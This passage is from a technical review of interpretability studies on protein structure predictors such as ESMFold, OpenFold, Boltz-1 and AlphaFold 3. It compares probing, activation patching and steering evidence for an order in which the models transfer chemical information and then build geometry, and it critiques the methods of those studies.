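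Lu and colleagues trained linear distance probes after each block of ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, using 400 proteins for training and 200 for testing. In all three models, R² was low at block 0, rose through the trunk and levelled off at about 0.9 in the late blocks. This agrees with the overall rise in Khire and colleagues' curves, but Lu and colleagues describe no pause in the middle. Their proteins, chosen for their helices and hairpins, may be simpler, and each probe used only one of the two vectors for a pair. Nobody has yet measured triangle violations in ESMFold or Boltz-1, so the repeated rise and fall has so far been found only in OpenFold.

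Lu and colleagues also used a decoder built into the models, which is the bias that the pair representation adds to the attention between two residues. In the middle and late blocks of all three models, this bias was clearly higher for residues in contact than for other pairs. The trunk's attention therefore receives information about contacts well before the final layer, whether or not a probe can recover the exact distances.

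## Do interventions confirm that chemistry comes before geometry?

The distance probes don't show when the pair representation starts to determine OpenFold's final structure, because later blocks might recompute or ignore the distances that a probe can read. To find out, researchers have to change the state at a chosen block and check whether the final structure changes with it.

Lu and colleagues did this for three structure predictors. Their first version, a workshop paper titled *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold*, covered only ESMFold. The later version, *Two Stages of Folding*, repeats the main experiments on OpenFold and Boltz-1. They conclude that in all three trunks, early blocks copy chemical properties of the residues, such as electric charge, into the pair representation, and late blocks develop distances and contacts there.

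### Copying a hairpin into a helix

Their main method is activation patching, which takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a donor protein that contains a beta hairpin, and save the state after every block.
2. Run the model on a target protein, and pick a place where two helices meet at a short loop.
3. At a chosen block, overwrite the target's state in that region with the donor's, lining up the two loops.
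4. Let the rest of the model run as usual, and check whether the output has a hairpin in that region.

If a hairpin appears, the donor's state at that block contained enough information to produce one, in a form that the remaining blocks use. Geiger and colleagues swapped activations in the same way, but they needed a written-out algorithm to predict the result. Here the prediction is only that the region changes shape.

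In ESMFold, the protein language model ESM-2 turns the input sequence into one vector per residue. The trunk's 48 blocks update this sequence representation together with a pair representation, which has one vector for each pair of residues and starts out with only their positions along the chain. Each block's sequence-to-pair pathway computes products and differences of two residues' vectors and adds the result to the vector for that pair. Its pair-to-sequence pathway uses the pair representation to bias the attention between residues.

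In the ESMFold study, Lu and colleagues used 95 helical proteins as targets and drew donors from about 80,000 hairpins in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. Each region covered 15 to 20 residues. With ten donors per loop, they made about 5,000 attempts. Patching both representations at all 48 blocks produced a hairpin in about 40% of the attempts.

This success rate is weak evidence about the trunk's computation. Patching every block replaces the final pair representation, which the structure module reads directly, so the researchers may just have pasted in the donor's finished distances. The hairpin test was also lenient, accepting strands of two residues when the donors' strands had five to ten.

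The informative experiment patched one representation at one block, using the roughly 2,000 cases where full patching had worked. Patching the sequence representation worked in blocks 0 to 7, with a success rate that fell from about 40% at block 0. Patching the pair representation worked only from about block 25, and its success rate reached about 20% by block 35. As a share of all 5,000 attempts, the two peaks are about 16% and 8%. Copying helices into hairpin proteins gave a similar pattern.

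Between blocks 8 and 24, neither kind of patch had much effect on its own, possibly because patching one representation makes it contradict the other. If the pair representation encodes a hairpin while the sequence representation still encodes helical residues, later blocks may restore the helix. Patching both at block 15 would show whether the two representations jointly determine the structure in the middle blocks.

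The decline in the pair patches' effectiveness at late blocks seems to be an artefact of which pairs were replaced. The standard patch replaced only pairs with both residues inside the region, and the trunk then needed several more blocks to adjust how the region fits with its neighbours. When the researchers also replaced pairs with one residue inside and one outside, patches stayed effective from block 25 to block 47. The start of the window barely moved, so it is more reliable than the end.

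### Why early pair patches fail

A pair patch at block 10 may fail because the donor's pair representation does not yet contain the hairpin, or because the target's later blocks overwrite it. Only the first cause would show that geometry comes late.

In ESMFold and OpenFold, patches to the pair representation work only in late blocks. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the sequence representation overwriting earlier patches. Results from Boltz-1 fit this explanation. In Boltz-1, the sequence representation updates the pair representation only in a four-block module that processes the alignment, before the main trunk of 48 Pairformer blocks. Pair patches worked across nearly the whole trunk.

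| | ESMFold | OpenFold | Boltz-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the sequence-to-pair pathway runs | Every block, strongest early | Every block, strongest early | Only blocks 0 to 3, before the Pairformer |
| Sequence patches work | In early blocks | In early blocks | In early blocks |
| Pair patches work | In late blocks | In late blocks | Across nearly the whole trunk |
| Disabling the pathway stops mattering once the disabled stretch starts after | Block 12 | Block 12 | Block 4 |

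If this explanation is right, the start at block 25 marks when the target's own sequence stops undoing a hairpin, rather than when the trunk works out the geometry. The donor's pair representation might have specified the hairpin much earlier, as it seems to in Boltz-1. To test this directly in ESMFold, one could patch the pair representation at block 12 and switch off the sequence-to-pair pathway from then on. If the hairpin survives, the pair representation already held it at block 12.

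### What the early blocks pass on

The evidence for an early transfer from sequence to pairs is stronger. In 400 cases where a sequence patch at block 0 had worked, Lu and colleagues tracked how far the pair representation z moved from the target's normal state towards the donor's:

α = (z_patched − z_target) · (z_donor − z_target) / ‖z_donor − z_target‖²

The value is 0 for the target's own state and 1 for the donor's. For example, if the target's state is (0, 0), the donor's is (4, 2) and the patched state is (3, 1), then α = (12 + 2)/20 = 0.7. The measure doesn't count movement perpendicular to the line between the target's and donor's states, so a patched state of (5, −3) also gives 0.7, although it is further from the donor's state than the target's state is.

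After the patch, almost all the movement towards the donor happened in the first ten blocks or so. When the researchers also switched off the sequence-to-pair pathway in blocks 0 to 10, the pair representation never became similar to the donor's, even though the pathway worked again in the remaining 37 blocks. This is the best evidence for a learned order. ESMFold's design allows the transfer to happen at block 20, so its weights must have come to depend on receiving the information early. The language models that identified John Lennon too late to look up his spouse failed in a similar way.

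They then switched off the pathway for 15 consecutive blocks at a time and counted hairpins. Hairpins became much rarer when the stretch fell within the first 20 blocks, but only slightly rarer when the stretch came later. Switching off the pathway from pairs back to the sequence had little effect at any depth, so the drop in hairpins was not a general result of cutting connections.

Boltz-1 showed the same early transfer, but its designers had put the pathway in the first four blocks, so only ESMFold and OpenFold can provide evidence that training produced this order. Even in those two models, part of the order is unavoidable, because a pair representation that starts with only chain positions has to receive information about the residues before it can hold the distances of a particular fold. However, the transfer is nearly complete after a quarter of the trunk, which was not inevitable.

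### Pushing the charges

Lu and colleagues looked at charge to find out which properties the trunk transfers. Lysine, arginine and histidine can carry a positive charge, and aspartate and glutamate carry a negative one. In many hairpins, oppositely charged residues face each other across the strands and help hold the strands together.

They computed a charge direction as a difference in means over 200 helical proteins. They averaged the sequence vectors for each type of charged residue, averaged those means within the positive and the negative group, subtracted one group's mean from the other's and scaled the result to length 1. Projecting a residue's vector onto this direction separated positive from negative residues almost perfectly within the first few blocks. This is unsurprising because the model receives the residue type as input, and the type determines the charge.

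The pair representation is more informative. At block 0, a linear probe could barely tell from the vector for a pair (i, j) whether residue i was charged. Accuracy then rose until about block 15 in ESMFold and OpenFold, and within the four alignment blocks in Boltz-1. It fell somewhat in blocks 35 to 47, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that the trunk turns chemical information into geometry. The probes can't show whether the trunk does this or simply loses the information.

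The researchers next used steering, which adds a chosen direction to the state during a run. In helical targets they added the charge direction to the residues of one helix and subtracted it from those of the other:

s_i′ = s_i + 3σ·v for the first helix, and s_i′ = s_i − 3σ·v for the second

Here v is the charge direction and σ is the standard deviation of residues' projections onto it. They applied the steering over 15 consecutive blocks in about 500 regions. They measured the share of facing residue pairs whose backbones formed a hydrogen bond, rather than looking for a complete hairpin. The share rose most when the steering started in blocks 0 to 5.

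As a control, they pushed both strands of 500 existing hairpins towards the same charge. The strands moved apart by about 10 Å when steering began in the earliest blocks, and by less the later it began. Opposite charges on helical targets brought the two helices closer. Above a threshold, the effect on small proteins grew smoothly with the strength of the push, then levelled off. It was largest in OpenFold and smallest in Boltz-1.

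This looks like electrostatic attraction and repulsion, but the controls don't rule out general disruption of the protein. The researchers applied same-charge steering to hairpins and opposite-charge steering to helices. The strands of a hairpin are already about as close as they can be, so almost any damage would separate them. Helices joined by a loop have room to move closer, so if disrupted proteins tend to collapse, the collapse would look like attraction. *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold* mentions that under strong steering the protein begins to fold in on itself, possibly because the resulting states are unlike any that occurred in training. The researchers discarded structures whose radius of gyration, a measure of overall size, fell below 0.7 times its normal value, but this removes only severe cases. Applying both kinds of steering to both kinds of protein would provide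 the missing control.

Even if the effect is electrostatic, whether a stretch of residues forms a strand depends on more than charge. It also depends on which residues avoid water and how readily each residue type adopts an extended shape. The researchers could also read residue identity from the early pair representation, but they steered only charge.

### A dictionary of pair features

An independent study of ESMFold supports the direction of the flow but not the description of the early pair representation as chemical. In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on both representations at five blocks (0, 12, 24, 36 and 47) and had a language model label each feature. They then estimated how much the features at one block contribute to those at the next sampled block by gradually scaling the earlier features up from zero and adding up the effect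 on the later ones.

About a third of what drives the pair features came from the sequence representation, while only about 6% of what drives the sequence features came from the pair representation. Removing an earlier feature changed the later feature it was supposed to drive 1.42 times as much as a matched control edit did, which is a real but modest effect.

The labels fit the two-stage account less well. Liu and colleagues classified 91% of the pair features as geometric, and when they grouped the pair labels into 18 concepts, none was a residue identity. Yet Lu and colleagues could read charge and residue identity from the pair representation by blocks 10 to 15, a range that includes block 12, one of the sampled blocks. A probe can find a weak signal if the researcher knows what to look for, while a sparse autoencoder with 16 active features per pair captures whatever dominates the state.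 If both results are right, the early pair representation contains chemical information, but that information is never its main content.

In the sequence representation, the share of geometric features fell with depth, from 75% at block 0 to 43% at block 47, so "chemistry before geometry" applies only to the pair representation. The sequence representation starts from a language model that already encodes a good deal of structure. Liu and colleagues found that adding the trunk's features to ESM-2's final layer did not help a probe predict whether a residue is buried inside the protein. It did help the probe predict whether two residues are in contact, raising the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) from 0.636 to 0.954.

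### Steering distances in the late blocks

The evidence for the second stage comes mainly from distances, which linear probes could predict with an R² of about 0.9 in the late blocks. Such a probe predicts the distance from the pair vector z_ij as d = w · z_ij + b, so subtracting a multiple of w from z_ij lowers the predicted distance. Lu and colleagues did this in ten consecutive blocks at a time for pairs of residues that would face each other in a hairpin, aiming for the typical 5.5 Å. Hydrogen bonds between the strands were most frequent, at about 40%, when the steered blocks fell within blocks 20 to 35.

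The researchers pushed each vector by 20σ, where σ is the standard deviation of pair vectors projected onto the probe's direction. Because the probe is linear, this lowers the predicted distance by 20 standard deviations of the predicted distances. If that standard deviation is 10 Å, the push lowers each prediction by 200 Å, while moving a pair from 20 Å to 5.5 Å would take only about 1.5σ. As described, the intervention pushes the pair representation far beyond any distance the probe was trained on, rather than setting it to 5.5 Å.

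Such an enormous push may still work because many of the trunk's operations normalise a pair vector before using it, which would turn the push into a strong signal that two residues are close. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the direction influences distance, but weak evidence that the trunk uses it as a calibrated scale. Plotting the output distance against the intended distance for a series of smaller pushes would show whether it does. Pushing towards larger distances broke the hydrogen bonds of an existing hairpin, but Lu and colleagues did not run that experiment in full.

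They found a more direct sign of a distance scale by multiplying the whole pair representation by a factor between 0 and 2 just before the module that produces coordinates. In 600 proteins, the average distance between residues grew steadily with the factor, by about 15 Å over the full range in ESMFold, 20 Å in OpenFold and 13 Å in Boltz-1. Scaling the sequence representation changed almost nothing. This shows that the coordinate module relies on the pair representation for size, but not when the trunk computed the distances.

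Pair patches also redirect attention. After a patch at block 27, attention rose by up to 400% between residues in contact only in the donor and fell between residues in contact only in the target. Blocking this effect on attention after the patch reduced hairpin formation by only 10–20%, so the pair representation affects the structure mostly by other routes, including its direct connection to the structure module.

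### A strand direction that does not steer

Experiments on Boltz-1 show why a readable property needs this kind of test. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the sequence representations of 389 proteins to identify helices, strands and coils (stretches that are neither). They then added each probe's direction to the representations of 97 other proteins. At the trunk's output, the helix direction raised the fraction of residues in helices by 0.039 more than a random vector of the same size, and the coil direction raised the coil fraction by 0.061.

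The strand direction identified strands well in the same 97 proteins, with an F1 score of 0.78. (F1 combines the share of strand residues the probe finds with the share of its finds that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) But adding this direction barely changed the strand fraction, raising it by no more than 0.003 at any of the 13 layers tested.

Jedryszek and colleagues suggest that this follows from the architecture. A strand is stable because it pairs with another strand, and the model stores that relation in the pair representation. In the Pairformer, information flows only from the pair representation to the sequence representation, so editing the sequence representation can't create a partner strand. This agrees with the results of Lu and colleagues, who induced hairpins in Boltz-1 by editing the pair representation. Jedryszek and colleagues did not edit the pair representation, so their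 explanation is untested in their setting.

Removing the helix or coil direction also changed the structure very little, by at most 0.004 in either fraction. A direction can therefore be sufficient to change the output without being necessary for it, probably because other directions carry the same information. Lu and colleagues' steering results also show only sufficiency, so they don't establish that the trunk normally uses the charge direction to fold hairpins.

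### Swapping representations between models

If three trunks develop the same kind of geometric representation, one model's pair representation should work inside another. Each model has its own coordinate system, so the representations first have to be aligned. Lu and colleagues used whitened Procrustes alignment:

1. Run both models on the same proteins and match up their vectors for the same residue pairs.
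2. Rescale each model's vectors so that they vary equally in every direction and the directions are uncorrelated.
3. Find the rotation that brings the matched vectors as close together as possible.
4. Test the map on residue pairs that it was not fitted to.

A rotation can't stretch or discard directions, so it is hard to get a good match by accident. When the researchers shuffled which residue pairs corresponded, the alignment failed completely, whereas more flexible methods such as ridge regression still reached an R² of 0.1 to 0.25.

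With the correct matches, alignment was poor at block 0 and improved quickly over blocks 5 to 15. It then levelled off at an R² of about 0.9 between ESMFold and OpenFold, 0.8 to 0.9 between OpenFold and Boltz-1, and 0.7 to 0.8 between ESMFold and Boltz-1.

The researchers then mapped a donor hairpin's pair representation from one model into another model's coordinates and patched it in. This worked in all six directions, but only in blocks 25 to 40. The success rate peaked at about 17% from OpenFold into ESMFold and 11% the other way, and typically at 5–12% when Boltz-1 was involved. ESMFold's own pair patches reached about 20%.

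This is strong evidence that the late pair representations are interchangeable to a useful degree, but weaker evidence that the models compute them in the same way. All three models learned to predict the same structures, so they need to represent the same distances by the end, and two encodings of the same distances may be easy to map onto each other however they were computed. A useful test would be to patch in a pair representation built only from the donor's known distances. If that worked as well as patching in another model's state, the swaps would show only that the models share a way of encoding distance.

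Boltz-1 again differs from the other two models in the earlier blocks. Patching in pair representations from its own donors works across nearly the whole trunk, but patching in those from the other models works only from block 25, although the alignment is already good by block 15. Boltz-1's pair representation may specify a hairpin earlier than the other models' do, or the alignment may capture most of the variation at block 15 but miss the part that matters for hairpins.

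### How far the two-stage result extends

The single-block results come only from cases where patching the whole trunk had already worked. This is reasonable for comparing blocks, since a region that can't become a hairpin can't be used to measure timing. But it favours cases where the last module responds to the donor's final pair representation, which are the cases where late pair patches should work best. The late stage could therefore look more effective than it is for a typical protein.

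The motif is also small, since a region of 20 residues contains only about 1% of the residue pairs in a protein of 200. A hairpin depends mostly on residues within that region, while a fold depends on how distant parts of the chain pack together, which the trunk may determine at other blocks.

Lu and colleagues list the physical plausibility of the altered structures as a limitation of their study, and the models' confidence in these structures can be low. A helical protein with another protein's hairpin pasted into it may be a structure that no real sequence would fold into. As a baseline, the researchers put the donor's hairpin sequence into the target's sequence and ran ESMFold normally, which produced hairpins less often than patching the trunk did. Some of the patched hairpins are therefore structures that ESMFold would not predict for the combined sequence, and their timing may differ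 from that of an ordinary prediction.

All the patching runs used a single pass through the trunk. Lu and colleagues justified this by showing that recycling adds little for short proteins, and in their measurements, predictions for proteins under 100 residues were nearly settled after one extra pass. But the targets in the later version had 100 to 400 residues, and ESMFold's predictions for proteins of that length kept changing over several passes. The two stages therefore describe only the first pass, and geometry might be decisive from the first block of a second one.

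### One geometric stage or two

The interventions and Khire and colleagues' distance curve both cover OpenFold with recycling off, so they can be compared block by block. Some of the intervention results below come from ESMFold, which behaved much like OpenFold in the experiments Lu and colleagues ran on both models.

| Blocks | Decoded distances in OpenFold | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | R² rises from 0.50, and a rough fold is readable by layer 9 | Sequence patches work, and the pair representation takes in sequence information |
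| 10 to 20 | R² reaches 0.83 | Neither kind of single-block patch has much effect |
| 20 to 33 | R² stays flat, and short distances become harder to read | Distance steering works best, and pair patches start to work |
| 33 to 47 | R² rises to 0.93 | Pair patches peak, and the standard patches then lose effect |

The two accounts agree that the pair representation holds the geometry and that the most accurate distances appear late. Khire and colleagues consider their results consistent with a late stage of spatial refinement.

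Lu and colleagues describe the first ten blocks as a period of chemical transfer with little explicit geometry, whereas in Khire and colleagues' data an average decoded shape already has the right overall fold by layer 9. Differences between the two studies' probes and proteins may explain part of this disagreement, and chain positions account for some of the distance information at block 0. But chain positions can't explain why the decoded shapes keep improving up to layer 18. The trunk must be adding information about the particular fold during those layers, so the chemical transfer and the first rough geometry overlap. The interventions show that this early geometry does not yet control the output on its own, even though a probe can read it.

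The two studies also differ on the number of geometric stages, mostly because they measured different things. Khire and colleagues' triangle violations fell in two separate periods, whereas Lu and colleagues describe a single late stage. Whether patching produces a hairpin is a yes-or-no outcome for a small region, so it can't show whether distances across the whole protein become more or less consistent. The two periods may also reflect only the size of the probes' errors, so the patching results don't need to reproduce them.

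Steering the distances worked best in blocks 20 to 35, almost exactly where the probe stopped getting better at reading them. By then, the distances were accurate enough to give the steering a useful direction, and enough blocks remained to adjust the rest of the structure. A plateau in a probe's score therefore doesn't mean that those blocks have little influence on the answer.

The results on the sequence side are the hardest to reconcile. Khire and colleagues' ablations suggest that processing the alignment matters well past block 12. Yet Lu and colleagues patched the sequence at block 0 and could then disable the sequence-to-pair pathway for 15 blocks, starting around block 12, with little effect on hairpins. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Khire and colleagues removed the MSA Transition from every remaining block, which leaves the network no chance to recover,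 and they scored the whole fold. A hairpin may need sequence information only early, while packing distant parts of the chain together may need it throughout. Disabling the sequence-to-pair pathway in OpenFold for short runs of blocks, and scoring both the hairpin and the whole fold, would test this.

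## Does the order hold in AlphaFold 3-type models and protein language models?

In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced both halves of AlphaFold 2's design, the trunk and the structure module. Patching results from Boltz-1, which copies the newer design, suggest that the order depends on the architecture.

### A trunk followed by denoising

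The newer trunk, the Pairformer, keeps the pair representation and one vector per residue, called the single representation. It has no MSA representation, because a short module processes the alignment beforehand. *Protenix-Mini* (2025) describes this whole stage as conditioning, because its output guides everything that follows.

A diffusion module then produces the coordinates. To train it, researchers take a known structure x_0 and add noise:

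x_σ = x_0 + σ · ε

Here ε is a random number drawn from a standard normal distribution for each coordinate, and σ is the noise level in ångströms. *Blitz* (2026) explains that the network receives the noisy coordinates, the noise level and the trunk's output, and learns to predict x_0. To predict a new structure, the module starts from pure noise, estimates the clean structure and moves the coordinates towards that estimate. It repeats this at progressively lower noise levels, usually for 200 steps. According to *A Model-Centric Review of Deep Learning for Protein Design* (2025), each step runs 30 attention blocks. The first three and last three connect nearby atoms, and the 24 in between connect residues across the whole chain.

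Researchers can therefore decode these models across layers or across denoising steps. The 24 middle blocks alone produce 4,800 states for each predicted structure (24 blocks × 200 steps). Decoding across steps needs no extra decoder, since the module outputs a complete structure at every step, much as HRM gives an answer after every segment.

An early estimate, like the structures decoded from AlphaFold 2's blocks, can be a compromise between several possibilities. A denoiser that minimises squared error learns to output the average of all the structures that fit its noisy input. If an atom sits 1.5 Å from its neighbour and is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the average puts it exactly on top of the neighbour, where no real atom could be. A clash in an early estimate may therefore mean only that the module has not yet determined the direction.

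### Four checkpoints in AlphaFold 3

Feldman and Skolnick (2026), in *AlphaInterp*, ran AlphaFold 3 on 400 single-chain proteins released after its training data ended. They saved the single and pair representations at four points:

- **A:** before the alignment module, although the input already includes how often each amino acid occurs at each position of the alignment.
- **B:** after the alignment module.
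- **C1:** after the first pass through the Pairformer.
- **CN:** after the tenth and last pass, just before the diffusion module.

Linear probes were trained on 80% of the proteins and tested on the rest. The table includes pTM, the model's own estimate of its TM-score.

| Quantity | Probe reads | Measure | Early score | Score at CN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pTM | Pair representation, averaged over the protein | R² | 0.34 (A) | 0.86 |
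| C-alpha distance | Pair vector | R² | 0.311 (A) | 0.474 |
| Contact within 8 Å | Pair vector | Balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance | 0.642 (A) | 0.703 |
| Helix, strand or coil | Single representation | Accuracy | 0.43 (B) | 0.57 |

Probes on the single representation recovered the identity of each amino acid almost perfectly at every checkpoint. The structural quantities became more readable from one checkpoint to the next, and none appeared suddenly. This fits a gradual build-up of geometry, but the study can't show the order of events inside the trunk because 48 Pairformer blocks lie between checkpoints B and C1.

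The low distance scores are puzzling because Lu and colleagues' linear probes reached an R² of about 0.9 in Boltz-1, a model of the same type. Feldman and Skolnick predicted experimental distances, but AlphaFold 3's structures had an average TM-score of 0.94 against experiment, so the choice of target should matter little. They report that nonlinear probes did no better. Their check on amino acid identity tested only the single representation, so it doesn't rule out a problem with the pair data. The upward trend is probably more reliable than the scores.

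The pTM result also needs caution. Feldman and Skolnick write elsewhere in the paper that states computed with an alignment predict pTM poorly, because almost all of those predictions are confident and there is little variation to explain. This is inconsistent with the R² of 0.86 reported under the same conditions.

Comparing proteins gives better evidence about where the fold takes shape. The researchers took 100 proteins in five groups. Proteins in the same group have similar folds but less than 25% sequence identity. They compared the pair representations of two proteins at residues in equivalent places in the fold. At C1 and CN, the representations were clearly more similar at these residues than at randomly chosen ones, but at A and B there was little difference. It therefore seems to be mainly the Pairformer that turns evidence about residues into a fold, as the trunks of OpenFold and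 ESMFold do.

Feldman and Skolnick also counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variation in the pair representations. The number rose from 16 at A to 32 at B, then fell to 19 at C1 and 17 at CN. They suggest that the alignment module spreads evolutionary evidence over many directions and the Pairformer then compresses it. Because they first averaged the pair representation over each protein, the result describes differences between proteins, not how the network organises the distances within one.

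### An intervention next to the output

Feldman and Skolnick then tested whether editing the pair representation at CN could change the model's confidence. They measured confidence by the entropy of the distogram, which is low when the probability for a pair of residues is concentrated in a few distance ranges.

Moving the pair vectors one standard deviation along their first principal component raised the average entropy by 0.0088. The change was 0.0044 for accurately predicted proteins and 0.0133 for poorly predicted ones. The same move along the second component lowered entropy by 0.0198. The average entropy was 1.39 in ordinary regions of another set of proteins in the study, so these changes are around 1% of that or less.

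Copying the pair representation of a nearly perfect prediction (TM-score 0.999) into poorly predicted proteins had the larger effect, lowering entropy by 0.268 on average. They conclude that geometric certainty can transfer between unrelated proteins.

This conclusion is too strong, because the distogram head is linear. For residues i and j it computes

z_ij = W·p_ij + b + W·p_ji + b

and converts the result into probabilities. If p_ij and p_ji come from the donor, the output for that pair is the donor's distogram, whatever the target protein is. A donor of 300 residues would replace the entire distogram of a target of 200 residues with part of its own. The drop in entropy therefore follows from the arithmetic. In the hairpin experiments on ESMFold, by contrast, up to 47 blocks still had to process the patched state.

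The researchers also passed the edited states only through the distogram head, not the diffusion module, so the experiment doesn't show whether the predicted coordinates or the model's reported confidence would change.

### From Boltz-1's trunk to its diffusion module

Jedryszek and colleagues followed the same kinds of information from the trunk into the diffusion module of Boltz-1. They sampled every second Pairformer layer, and eight layers of the diffusion module at five of its 200 steps, and trained a separate linear probe at each place. The table compares the probes' F1 scores at the last trunk layer and at the deepest diffusion layer they sampled.

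| Property | Trunk | Diffusion module |
|---|---|---|
| Coil | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Helix | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Strand | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Disordered region | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Signal peptide (a short tag that directs a protein to its destination) | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Disulfide bond (a chemical link between two cysteines) | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Amino acid identity | 1.00 | 0.66 |

Secondary structure remains as readable as before, while sequence chemistry becomes much harder to extract. The labels for signal peptides and disulfide bonds cover only 99 proteins and leave many residues unlabelled, which lowers the values in both columns. The drop for amino acid identity is the strongest evidence, since every residue has a known identity.

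This resembles the decline in charge information that Lu and colleagues found late in the trunks. The diffusion module may still use the chemical information without storing it in its own states, since it receives the trunk's output as an input.

Helices were readable even at the first and noisiest diffusion step, but the trunk had already supplied them, so this doesn't mean that the diffusion module works out helices first. Within the trunk, helix, strand and coil were also readable at every depth, with F1 scores between 0.79 and 0.90. As with the pocket probes on the same trunk, the curve therefore has no point where the signal first appears.

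The steering results were less uniform. Steering along the strand direction did not increase strands but turned some helix into coil. The helix and coil effects were concentrated in low-confidence structures, where the coil fraction rose by 0.094, compared with 0.025 in the others.

When the directions were added at earlier layers, coil steering first had a detectable effect at layer 24, where it raised the coil fraction by 0.094, compared with 0.061 at layer 47. The effect starts this late partly because the standard push was less than 5% of the size of the state at layers 0 to 12, compared with 15–24% from layer 20. In a follow-up with stronger pushes on 16 proteins, steering had an effect at layer 12 but not at layer 0, even with pushes of the same relative size as those that worked at layer 47. So secondary structure can be read from the trunk's single representation from the first layer,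 but changing it there has no lasting effect on the prediction.

Nobody has a comparable causal result for the diffusion module. When Jedryszek and colleagues tried to erase secondary structure there, the control edits alone moved the atoms by a median of 7.9 to 10.8 Å, so they could not interpret the test. Kim, Vonessen and Finn (2026), in *bish-bash-fold*, trained sparse autoencoders on the diffusion modules of AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 along the denoising steps and found that AlphaFold 3 is less sensitive to degraded inputs, while Boltz-2 depends more on the trunk's output. Results from Boltz-1's diffusion module may therefore not carry over to AlphaFold 3.

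### Global arrangement before local geometry

In a common description of denoising, the model places chains and folds first and repairs local geometry after about step 160 of 200. The BLOPIG blog post *Analyzing AlphaFold 3's Diffusion Trajectory* tracked the physical energy of the samples, the number of clashes and distorted bonds, the noise level, and the size of the diffusion module's updates over the steps. The energy and the number of clashes and distorted bonds stayed high until about step 160, when the noise level reaches 1 Å, and then fell sharply.

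The noise schedule explains why this happens at step 160. The noise level at a fraction τ of the way through the steps is

σ(τ) = (σ_max^(1/7) + τ · (σ_min^(1/7) − σ_max^(1/7)))^7

With AlphaFold 3's standard settings, σ_max is 2,560 Å and σ_min is 0.0064 Å, which gives:

| Step | 0 | 50 | 100 | 130 | 160 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise level (Å) | 2,560 | 490 | 56 | 10 | 1 | 0.006 |

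The post's wording suggests that it measured energy and violations on the noisy coordinates. If so, nearly every bond must look broken while the noise is several ångströms, regardless of what the network has computed, because bonds between carbon atoms are only about 1.5 Å long. The sharp fall near step 160 would then follow from the noise schedule. Measuring violations in the module's estimate of the clean structure at each step would be more informative.

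The post also doesn't measure the global arrangement, because none of the four quantities compares the fold at an intermediate step with the final fold. It says in one place that samples take their proper global shape only in the last steps, and in another that the model builds the global structure first. The measurements don't show which statement is right.

*Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (2026) provides better evidence, because it tracks the clean estimate. The sampler adds fresh noise at each step while the noise level is above 1 Å, which in this study lasted until step 154. Just before that point, the estimate was within 1 Å of the final structure. The difference then dropped to about 0.1 Å, and a score of local accuracy levelled off. The overall structure is therefore settled before the last quarter of the steps. A curve of TM-score against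 step for the clean estimates would show when it first appears.

The researchers also intervened on local geometry, moving atoms by up to 0.45 Å to remove physical violations. Corrections made only in the noisy phase had almost no effect on the final number of violations, because each step in that phase added noise about ten times larger than the correction. In the last steps, the module moved atoms by less than 0.1 Å, so corrections survived and accumulated.

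The evidence supports the view that the broad arrangement settles before the fine geometry, but much of this order is built into diffusion. At a noise level of 10 Å, the input can't carry details of 1 Å, so those details have to come later or from the trunk. ESMFold, by contrast, transfers sequence information early even though its architecture would have allowed the transfer at other depths. Results from different samplers are easier to compare by noise level than by step number, because the number of steps can vary widely. *Blitz*, for example, trains a faster version of the diffusion module to imitate the original in far fewer steps.

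### Lenses on protein language models

Protein language models learn from sequences alone or from sequences with some structural information. ESM-2, which supplies ESMFold's input, learns by predicting masked amino acids. It outputs a probability for each amino acid, so researchers can apply the logit lens and tuned lens directly.

Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, decoded the intermediate layers of 26 protein language models from seven families: ESM2, ESM3, DPLM, DPLM2, Profluent-E1, ProGen2 and ProGen3. The ProGen models predict the next amino acid in a sequence, and the others fill in hidden ones. For the main analysis, the researchers used 40 proteins and a tuned lens for each layer. In models that fill in hidden amino acids, they hid 15% of each sequence and decoded the hidden positions.

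Siji and colleagues found that in many models, the KL divergence between the lens's output and the final output changed little at first and fell more clearly in later layers. The lens's top choice often matched the final one at a fairly high share of positions in early layers, and that share stayed stable through much of the network. They conclude that the top choice is often fixed well before the last layer and that later layers mainly adjust the confidence in it.

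ESM2 fits this summary less well. Agreement with the final choice was lower in its early layers and, in the larger versions, rose most in the last few layers, so some top choices in those versions must change very late.

High early agreement is also easier to reach with 20 amino acids than with 50,000 tokens. Suppose a model predicts leucine, the most common amino acid, at 30% of hidden positions because it has little evidence there. A lens that always predicted leucine would agree with the model 30% of the time without using any information from the protein. Applying a tuned lens to the input embeddings, before any layer has run, would give the right baseline.

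The researchers also skipped one layer at a time at some positions and measured how much later layers changed at the other positions. Skipping an early layer usually had a large effect, while skipping a late one had little. In the 15-billion-weight version of ESM2, many layers in the second half had little effect. This matches what Csordás and colleagues found in Llama, where late layers affect the output but have little effect on later computation.

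In ESM3, which takes in structure as well as sequence, the early layers instead had the weakest effects. Running the model on the sequence alone and then on the structure alone produced states that were similar for roughly the first 60% of the layers and diverged afterwards. Siji and colleagues suggest that ESM3 first brings the two kinds of input into a common form and does most of its task-related work later. This is plausible, but it rests on similarity between states, which doesn't show what the early layers contribute.

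In a separate test, the researchers used each layer's output to predict how mutations affect a protein, on 217 sets of laboratory measurements. They applied the model's own output head without retraining it. In ESM2 models with at least 650 million weights, performance was strong by the middle layers and improved little towards the end. In ESM3, it was flat for about the first 60% of the depth. That could be because the early layers' format doesn't match what the output head expects, as may have happened in TabPFN, rather than because those layers make no progress.

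These experiments decode amino acids, so they can't show whether a protein language model computes chemistry before geometry. They do suggest that the late layers of most of these models refine an answer whose main parts are already present. Distance probes could be trained and tested at each layer of ESM-2 in the same way as on ESMFold's trunk, which would make the results from ESM-2 and the trunk comparable.

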